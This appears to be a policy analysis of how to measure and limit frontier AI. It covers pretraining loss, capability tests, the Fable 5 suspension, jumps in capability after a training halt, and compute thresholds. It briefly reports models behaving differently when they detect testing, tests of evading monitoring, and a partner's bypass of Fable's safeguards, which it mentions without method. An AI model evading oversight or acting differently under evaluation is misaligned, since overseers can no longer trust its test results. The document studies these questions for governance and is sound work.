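### Limits on how well a model predicts text

If compute is only a rough sign of capability, regulators might do better to measure capability more directly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers compare their models by pretraining loss and use it in shared safety standards.

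At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Pretraining loss is calculated on text that the model has not seen before:

loss = average of −log(p)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is the same measure with the logarithm undone, so a model that always assigned the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

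OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own internal source code, according to the German trade site KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to a summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Pachocki calls for limits based on perplexity and other measurements, in a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

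Loss has one clear advantage over compute because it falls when a developer finds a better training method, even if the developer uses no more chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who prefers loss to compute for this reason.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is a reply from Anthropic by its chief science officer. Kaplan welcomes the data and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. First, it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as programming and receives rewards for good results. According to the Chinese report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's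 combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Mowshowitz observes that on OpenAI's own curve, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. (Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement.) Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models began improving about 90% faster in April 2024, while loss was barely changing. These findings also undermine Heim and Koessler's advice, reasonable in early 2024, to count only pretraining compute. A regulator who followed it now would overlook one of the main ways models improve.

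Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a loss limit. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and calculated how fast capability rose among models with the same perplexity. It rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov calls far from certain, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect could be smaller, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would probably work harder on everything else.

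Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could easily make the loss look worse on purpose without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to every token containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick immediately, but subtler ones, such as an unusual choice of training data, would be harder to distinguish from honest research.

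The third argument is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that Anthropic, in its reply, said companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

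Comparing companies is a smaller problem. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, and Davidmanheim notes that this lowers their perplexity per token and makes them look closer to any fixed limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company uses its own data and units. But researchers can correct for different tokens, as Ivanov did, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily build a shared test set.

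Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because a flawed standard would slow development somewhat and companies could improve it later. They would like the proposal much better if it also limited research into more efficient training. Otherwise, companies would accumulate unused improvements, which a rival could steal or the companies could apply all at once when the limit was lifted. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, calls perplexity a bad basis for a slowdown and would rather cap compute.

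### Tests of what models can do

According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan would track loss along with how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Direct tests of this kind would distinguish o3 from GPT-4o, which pretraining loss cannot do. They would also work for the small military models that worry Gupta and Reddie, since an evaluator can measure how well a model recognises a warship without knowing how many chips it was trained on.

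The main weakness of capability tests is that they require a model that already exists. Heim and Koessler therefore reject them as a first filter, though they want them at the next stage.

A test can also understate what a model can do. Evaluators see only what it does with the inference compute and tools they give it, while someone may later use 100 times as much compute or fine-tune the model for one purpose. The result also depends on the choice of questions. Gupta and Reddie criticise an existing test of knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, because a model can answer detailed questions about a chemical without being able to work out how to make it. They propose their own tests, but acknowledge that developers could train models to do well on them and that whoever chooses the tests decides which harms count.

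Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as loss falls and today's main methods of checking models' behaviour to get worse. If so, capability tests will become less trustworthy for the models that regulators most need to understand.

Some alternatives measure the company instead of the model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of a developer's research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee those systems, and how the developer divides its compute. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems so they can monitor such figures. The evaluators would need that access because a cloud company's records can show how many chips a developer used but not how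 much of the research an AI system did.

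## The case that restrictions create dangers of their own

Better measurements would help regulators identify the right models. Some critics would still object, because they worry less about which models a rule covers than about the power it gives to the people who administer it and the companies it favours.

### Fewer hands on the technology

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai warns that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail or backfire, and would concentrate power in ways that cannot last. He wants a balance between defending society and letting society defend itself. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) raises a similar concern, arguing from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

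This objection matters more as AI becomes more powerful. Permission to build a model that is only a better search engine gives a company a commercial advantage. But a model that can do the work of thousands of skilled hackers or intelligence analysts would let whoever holds it spy on opponents and break into their systems, and nobody else would have a comparable model to defend themselves with. If governments license such models because they are dangerous, only a few companies and the government that issues the licences will have them.

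Control over chips could add to that power. Uranium's main uses are bombs and electricity, so inspectors can guard it without watching the people who use the electricity. People can use AI chips to design drugs, answer a shop's customers or train dangerous models, and a regulator may have to look at what they are computing to tell the difference.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also argue that restrictions make society more fragile. They use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits how many people can obtain powerful AI, including chip export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models. Such policies leave fewer models on the market, so more products depend on each one and a single flaw exposes them all. Worms written for Microsoft Windows spread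 in the same way in the 2000s, when most of the world's computers ran it. Nonproliferation also fails abruptly if a thief leaks a model's weights or a hostile state learns to train its own, and a society that relied on it will have neglected its other defences.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect restrictions to escalate. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they call chip export controls a modest measure, but think the controls delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most. A government that wanted more delay would have to license the release of models, restrict open weights and perhaps limit the movement of researchers. They ask advocates of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop. Sastry and colleagues do set a limit by exempting small-scale computing, but a government frightened by an attack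 might not respect it.

### What resilience can and cannot do

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". In practice, this mostly means placing defences at the likely targets of an attack rather than where the model is built.

Some critics of restrictions use fraudulent email as their simplest example. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether it came from a marketer or a thief, so training a model to refuse does little good. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work no matter who or what wrote the message.

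Kapoor and Narayanan point out that after early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, companies paid people to report software flaws, tested their programs automatically and repaired them faster. Some of the testing tools have long found flaws at a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them. These tools helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan favor funding AI-assisted software testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, which cannot afford it themselves.

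Instructions alone are not enough to make a biological weapon. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can have suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA, track who obtains dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to try to get past these checks. These measures would also work against an attacker who never used AI.

Resilience has limits, some of which Kapoor and Narayanan concede. The transition to a safer internet was painful, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Building defences also takes many organisations, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American federal government is bad at coordinating and paying for this work. That weakens their comparison, because they judge nonproliferation by how governments would carry it out in practice and should judge resilience the same way.

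A more basic limit is that resilience depends on surviving the first attack and learning from it. Banks can learn from fraud because they face it daily and each case costs relatively little. An engineered pathogen might kill millions before anyone could improve the screening that missed it, and screening does nothing about suppliers who refuse to take part.

The case against restrictions is harder still to make for loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, and that spreading powerful AI more widely risks letting one loose. They accept this risk because they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative danger they discuss. A reader who thinks loss of control is likely has no such reason to accept the risk.

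The best reply to the concentration argument is that restriction can give society time to become more resilient. When Anthropic released its Mythos 5 model in June 2026, it gave access only to a small group of trusted partners, to use in defending computer systems. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves think that testing models before release could help defenders prepare. Even a few months might be enough to repair widely used software, though probably not for every hospital to install the repairs.

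High thresholds also add little to existing concentration, because few organisations could afford a training run above them anyway. Howard's objection is therefore much stronger against bans on open weights or licences for cheap training runs than against Europe's reporting and testing duties. It is strongest where officials can decide case by case who may use a model.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

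In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House drafted an executive order inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for review before release. President Trump called off the signing in May, about three hours before it was due, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned that morning, reportedly to warn that voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the delay made heavy-handed government intervention more likely because, without a settled process, officials would respond to the next scare with hastily assembled measures.

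The version of the order that Trump signed on 2 June stated that it created no licensing requirement. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its partners and Fable 5 to the public. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June ordering it to cut off access to two models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

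The government did not publicly identify a specific threat. The official case comes mostly from Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein (2026) relays in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. A trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards that Sacks said could make a cyber weapon work. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. A senior White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026).

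Anthropic disputes the danger in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave that last task to at least eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and all of them could do it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the Atlantic Council notes that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. If they are right, the order took a useful tool away from defenders, while attackers could easily get the same help elsewhere.

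The legal tool came from the controls on chips. Rozenshtein explains that the Commerce Department can write to a single company and require a licence immediately, without public consultation, and that it had used such letters to block chip sales to China. Nobody had enforced export controls against access to an AI model before. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis doubtful. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but it restricted people from everywhere. It also treated answering a user's prompt as an export, although the user never receives the model's weights or code.

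Earlier that month, a writer at Just Security, a law and policy publication, had predicted that the courts would immediately obstruct any permit scheme that had no basis in statute. One plaintiff sued on 23 June, and a week later the Commerce Department lifted the controls after private negotiations. Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. It had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new safeguard that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though the company concedes that the safeguard interrupts harmless programming work more often. Mythos came back only for American organisations that the government had approved.

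By then the government had also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American company before a launch. Even Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, now warned against restricting access to American models, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely only after the administration approved it on 8 July.

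In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, both concluded that the United States now in effect licensed frontier models. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that no single step created a licence, but companies had seen what happened to Anthropic and could no longer treat a government request as optional. The government finished its "voluntary" framework in August without publishing it. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

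Conner imagines a president giving one party's campaign early access to a new model, or holding back a company's release to help a competitor the president's family has invested in. These cases are hypothetical, but the administration was already in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. Conner acknowledges that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Because the evidence is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the order was justified or vindictive.

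Defenders of restriction can answer that officials abuse this kind of power more easily when no law defines it. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute. The Atlantic Council article proposes published criteria and a right of appeal. Before suspending a widely used model, officials would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence. Another writer at Just Security thinks the June framework's main flaw is that it is voluntary, because only a binding rule can restrain an uncooperative developer.

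These reforms would make abuse easier to expose but would not rule it out. The June order lasted nineteen days, so a 30-day limit would not have shortened it, and a few weeks offline can cost a company a great deal. The danger is greater with chips that a regulator could switch off remotely, because an official could then stop all of a company's computing, including work unrelated to the model in dispute.

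### A jump when a halt ends

A halt to training could create a danger even if everyone who ran it was honest. Suppose governments stop developers for two years from training anything more capable than today's best models, while factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods. When the halt ends, developers can use all the new chips and methods at once. Larsen, Lifland and Westover had a similar worry about limits on pretraining loss.

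A simple calculation shows how large the jump could be. Assume that the halt lasts two years, that the world's stock of AI chips triples each year and that algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold each year. Assume also that each developer keeps the same share of the chips, trains for the same length of time as before, and finds that methods tested in small experiments still work in large ones. Then the "effective compute" available for one training run, meaning compute adjusted for better methods, grows by:

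3² × 6² = 9 × 36 = 324

Without a halt, developers would have reached the same level after two years. But if they had trained a new model every six months, each would have used only about 4.2 times as much effective compute as the last. After the halt, they could make the whole increase in a single model. There would be no intermediate models in which people might notice a new danger while it was still small or discover that a safeguard had stopped working. There would also be nine times as many chips to run copies of the new model as soon as it was ready.

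The result depends heavily on what else the governments limit:

| During the two-year halt | Growth in chips | Growth in efficiency | Possible jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and research continue as before | 9× | 36× | 324× |
| Research slows, so efficiency rises sixfold in two years | 9× | 6× | 54× |
| Chip stock stays the same, research continues | 1× | 36× | 36× |
| Chip stock stays the same, research slows | 1× | 6× | 6× |
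| Both stop completely | 1× | 1× | none |

Under these assumptions, better methods account for more of the jump than extra chips do. Governments could limit chip production through a handful of manufacturers, but they would find it much harder to stop people from having ideas and testing them on a small scale. A fixed stock of chips would still probably slow researchers down, because they need chips for their experiments. But a halt would free the chips that developers now use for large training runs, and some of those could go to experiments.

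The size of the jump also depends on how governments define the halt. If they only forbid training runs above a fixed number of FLOP, developers can keep training better models below the limit as their methods improve. Effective compute then rises 36-fold during the halt. The halt therefore stops less progress, and the jump at its end is smaller because it comes only from the ninefold growth in chips.

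Governments could reduce the danger by ending the halt gradually, letting effective compute grow from its old level at the earlier rate of 18-fold a year. Developers would then follow their original path two years late, with no larger steps between models. But they would always have the means to train a model with 324 times as much effective compute as the rules allowed, so the temptation to cheat would not fade. A gradual exit also requires someone to still be in control when the halt ends, so it would not help if a country withdrew or if a breakthrough made training so cheap that nobody could enforce the limit. Kapoor and Narayanan have this kind of failure in mind when they warn that the damage will be greater "when the dam eventually breaks".

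Even a two-year halt that ended in a sudden jump in capabilities might be worthwhile if researchers could make progress with the models they already have. If they can only learn how to control stronger models by studying slightly stronger ones, most of the delay would be wasted. But if they need time to understand existing models, or to build the defences that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, the delay could be worth more than gradual improvement.

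This argument applies to halts on training, and it partly supports the case for chip controls. Governments are better able to enforce a limit on the number of chips than any other measure in the table, and such a limit makes the eventual jump smaller.

### Researchers, small firms and poorer countries

The June dispute began because researchers outside Anthropic had found a way past its safeguards. Restrictions can make such work harder. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when only a few companies have the expertise to build the best models, only those companies' researchers have the deep access that safety research needs. The June order excluded even some of these researchers, since it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein observes that a control on weights could shut out the people who would have to fix the problem. Foreign government testers might also lose access. Britain's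 AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before its launch, but Conner considers it an open question whether the new American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The American and British public compute programmes for academics offset part of this loss. A university that receives chips can study open-weight models or train small ones, but it cannot examine a closed model's weights unless the developer grants access. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised compute for government research and opened a programme for outsiders to report ways around Fable's safeguards. These offers are useful, but the company still decides what outsiders may see. Narayanan and Kapoor would also give legal protection to researchers who test models.

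Small firms rarely come near a compute threshold, so a rule that applies only above one has little direct effect on them. A system that lets selected partners use a new model first poses a greater risk to them. GPT-5.6 was limited to approved partners for only twelve days, but Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that companies outside the group may be less prepared for new cyberattacks, and that officials who help choose the partners can favour some companies over others. Kristian Stout, a scholar quoted in the International Center for Law and Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, also warns that voluntary review could turn into gatekeeping that favours established companies.

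People in other countries can lose access because of American rules they have no vote on. Reddy (2026) notes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that within weeks of the executive order, the US government had shaped the release of two of the most powerful models. The June letter applied equally to a nurse in Kenya and a Russian intelligence officer. The November 2026 chip licence requirement for countries such as Indonesia and Brazil similarly delays local universities and companies that have done nothing wrong.

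This loss is easy to overstate. Anthropic's older models stayed online throughout the June ban, and most people who use AI for teaching, translation or medical advice do not need the newest model. Poorer countries also have much to gain from any restriction that prevents cyberattacks or pandemics, since many have weaker defences. Their hospitals and banks would gain more if they could also use the restricted models to find flaws in their own systems. Anthropic said in June that it was working with the US government to extend access to Mythos 5 to partners abroad.

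## How much computing power a dangerous system needs

The benefits of limiting access to chips can outweigh the burden on researchers, small firms and poorer countries only if dangerous systems need a great deal of computing power. The computing power needed for any given capability falls every year. How long a restriction can keep a capability out of reach depends on how fast this requirement falls, and on whether it falls as fast for a developer with few chips.

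### Scaling laws and algorithmic efficiency

Developers buy so much compute because of scaling laws. If they train a series of models by the same method, each with more compute than the last, the models' errors in predicting text shrink along a smooth curve, roughly:

error = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute and E is the error that would remain however large C became, because no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers fit A and α to their own models. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute removes about 11% of the error above E. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reports a similar pattern for practical tasks. In two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the logarithm of the length of task a model could complete rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its training compute.

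A scaling law describes one training method, and a better method lets developers reach any given capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Most tests for AI models become too easy within years or even months, so a single test cannot compare models from distant years. The paper links many tests statistically to place all the models on one scale of capability, then estimates how much less compute newer models needed to reach the same point.

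At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. About 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, running at full speed, would take a year to perform 10^26 operations. Two years later, about 280 of them could reach that capability in a year. That is 35 servers with eight chips each, or perhaps 100 servers at the speeds developers achieve in practice.

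The sixfold figure is very uncertain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates about 3.5-fold a year, and some people in the field suggest tenfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

### How long a lead in compute lasts

Suppose a leading developer reaches a capability with C FLOP, and a rival can afford only C/R. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years the capability takes C/g^t. The rival can afford it once g^t = R, and taking logarithms of both sides gives:

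lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

| Leader's compute compared with rival's | Lag if g = 3.5 | Lag if g = 6 | Lag if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 22 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| 100 times | 44 months | 31 months | 24 months |

Because the lag grows with the logarithm of the ratio, denying a rival half its compute delays it by only about five months at the sixfold rate. Leaks matter less than one might expect for the same reason, since a rival that doubles its compute by smuggling also gains only about five months.

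The formula holds only under several conditions, and some of them are doubtful:

- The rival learns each new method as soon as the leader does. If the leader can keep its methods secret for a year, the lag is a year longer.
- The rival's compute stays constant. If it grows by a factor of h each year, g × h replaces g in the formula. With sixfold efficiency gains and fourfold growth in compute, a tenfold gap lasts about nine months instead of 15.
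- The rival trains its own model. Distillation or stolen weights would shorten the lag.
- New methods save as much compute in small training runs as in large ones.
- Researchers keep finding new methods at the same rate, however many chips they have.

A rival that doesn't meet the second or third condition catches up sooner. The last two conditions matter most for the dispute about chips, because if they are false, a chip shortage slows a rival more than the table suggests.

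### What Anthropic disclosed

Until December 2026, outsiders mostly had to estimate how much compute the newest models took. The highest estimate published by Our World in Data, which uses figures from Epoch AI's database, was about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top seven models came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest leading ones, had no figure.

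It was therefore a surprise when Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Many took far less. These figures include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

Kaplan explained that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capability in recent years. As 机器之心 reports, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP on any single run, even if it didn't limit the speed of its research. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning.

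From July to September 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Even at 2024 prices, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $100 million, or about 1% of that. Customers use much of the rest, but a regulator who looks only at the largest training run will miss most of what the company does with its chips.

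This is awkward for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both use 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model. Sam McCandlish, who announced the figures for Anthropic, thinks an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, already fell outside the rules because they relied on this threshold alone. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June. The company expects a lower threshold to affect it more than most of its competitors because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

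Lowering the threshold would help, but not for long. At the sixfold rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take less than 10^25 in about 15 months. To keep covering models with the same capability, lawmakers would have to cut the threshold sixfold every year, and each cut would bring in more developers with less money to spend on compliance.

The disclosure also started an argument about whether inspectors could verify an international agreement by monitoring compute. backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for most such proposals. One of them, Plan A, would let developers publish better algorithms, assuming that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If much smaller clusters are enough, publishing the algorithms would help anyone hiding one. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A's designers had assumed,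 and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so its strongest ones, Fable and Mythos, may have used more. Nesov guessed that Fable 5 might have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If methods discovered since then cut the compute needed to a third, a developer starting now would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it.

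These figures are guesses, but Nesov is right that an agreement to contain models as capable as Fable 5 fails when a model that good can be trained on a cluster that inspectors do not watch, however little compute a weaker Claude model took. Starting from Nesov's 10^26 FLOP, the compute needed would fall to 10^25 FLOP in 15 months at the sixfold rate, or in 22 months at the 3.5-fold rate. Inspectors would then have to look well beyond the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

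### Better data or better models

Rivals will struggle to copy efficiency gains that come from a few companies' secrets, but secrecy offers little protection if the gains come from material anyone can download. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the contribution of training data from that of model design.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose a public collection of training text and a published recipe for building and training a model. They then trained models on combinations of recipes and text from different years, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text, or the reverse. The oldest collection held only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest drew on the whole internet and used another model to select the most useful text. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice,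 because prediction errors on different texts are not comparable.

At a training budget of 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements in data were worth as much as 12.0 times more compute, and improvements in model methods over the same period were worth 3.7 times more. The gains were largely independent, so better model methods did not need a particular collection of text to work.

Multiplying them gives a 44-fold gain in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, well short of sixfold. Part of the gap is there because Patel and Han tested only public methods and left out reinforcement learning and everything else that happens after pretraining. The size of the runs may matter too. A single A100 can perform 10^19 operations in about nine hours, and a frontier run of 10^26 FLOP is ten million times larger.

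Patel and Han themselves doubt that the ratio between data and models applies at the frontier. Small models have little capacity, so developers have to choose training text carefully. A large model may learn more from a huge, uneven collection than from a small, clean one repeated dozens of times. The main value of new designs may have been to make very large runs possible by keeping training stable and within memory limits, a benefit that experiments with small models cannot detect.

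The result is still a reason not to rely on chips alone. A company can download a better public dataset in an afternoon and benefit from it without doing the research behind it. Developers who want to preserve a lead should therefore guard how they select and produce training data at least as closely as their model designs. But gains from public data may run out. Researchers can improve datasets only so much by filtering the internet again, and Patel and Han did not test whether AI-written text can replace text from the internet. If datasets stopped improving, efficiency would improve more slowly and a lead in compute would last longer.

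### Gains that appear only in large runs

Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured improvement may come from a handful of methods that help more as training runs grow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example. A "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parts for each word, might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

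Davidson asks whether AI systems that do AI research could make software improve explosively without any additional chips. Ordinary measurements of efficiency may exaggerate that possibility. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times. But with 10^25 FLOP, the 2026 methods might have matched what the 2025 methods achieve with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A company whose compute did not grow would then have gained a factor of only 2.5.

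Davidson thinks this distortion is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and their training runs do not grow much in that time. That is reasonable for a leading company with a great deal of compute, but less so for a rival that chip controls keep at a hundredth of the leader's level for years, because many of the leader's methods may never help at that scale. Even with Davidson's modest figures, a tenfold gap in compute would last 2.5 years if efficiency rose 2.5-fold a year, compared with 1.9 years if it rose 3.3-fold.

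Methods that need large runs are therefore the best evidence that chip controls work better than the simple formula implies. But this protection is fragile, because if the rival already knows the methods and then obtains more chips, it can get all the delayed gains at once.

### Finding new methods takes compute

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a shortage also slows the discovery of better methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research:

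speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes the work of AI systems as well as people. If a developer loses half its research compute and labour stays the same, progress slows to 0.5^0.45, or 73%, of its former speed. Losing 90% would slow it to about 35%. To make up for losing half, the developer would need about 76% more labour.

These figures may be too low for a shortage that affects all of a company's chips, because AI systems now do part of the research and they also run on chips. In a laboratory where AI did all the work, halving the chips would halve both the labour and the experiments, so progress would fall by half.

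The formula has become important because of a dispute about why Anthropic's models are improving faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study of the company by a team from METR between August and October 2026. The team examined performance data, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The team tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

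The doubling is uncertain. The estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the team analysed the test scores, and it fell to 1.4-fold when they included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot see how the evaluators arrived at 80%.

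Tadepalli thinks that figure overstates AI's contribution. When AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to buy more research compute. After allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours rules that restrict research compute.

A third explanation is that Anthropic benefited from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's reasoning models produced the acceleration of 2024, and Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist suspects that the two companies got the same benefit at different times. If so, neither AI researchers nor extra experiments caused the doubling, and it is weak evidence of how much a limit on research compute would achieve.

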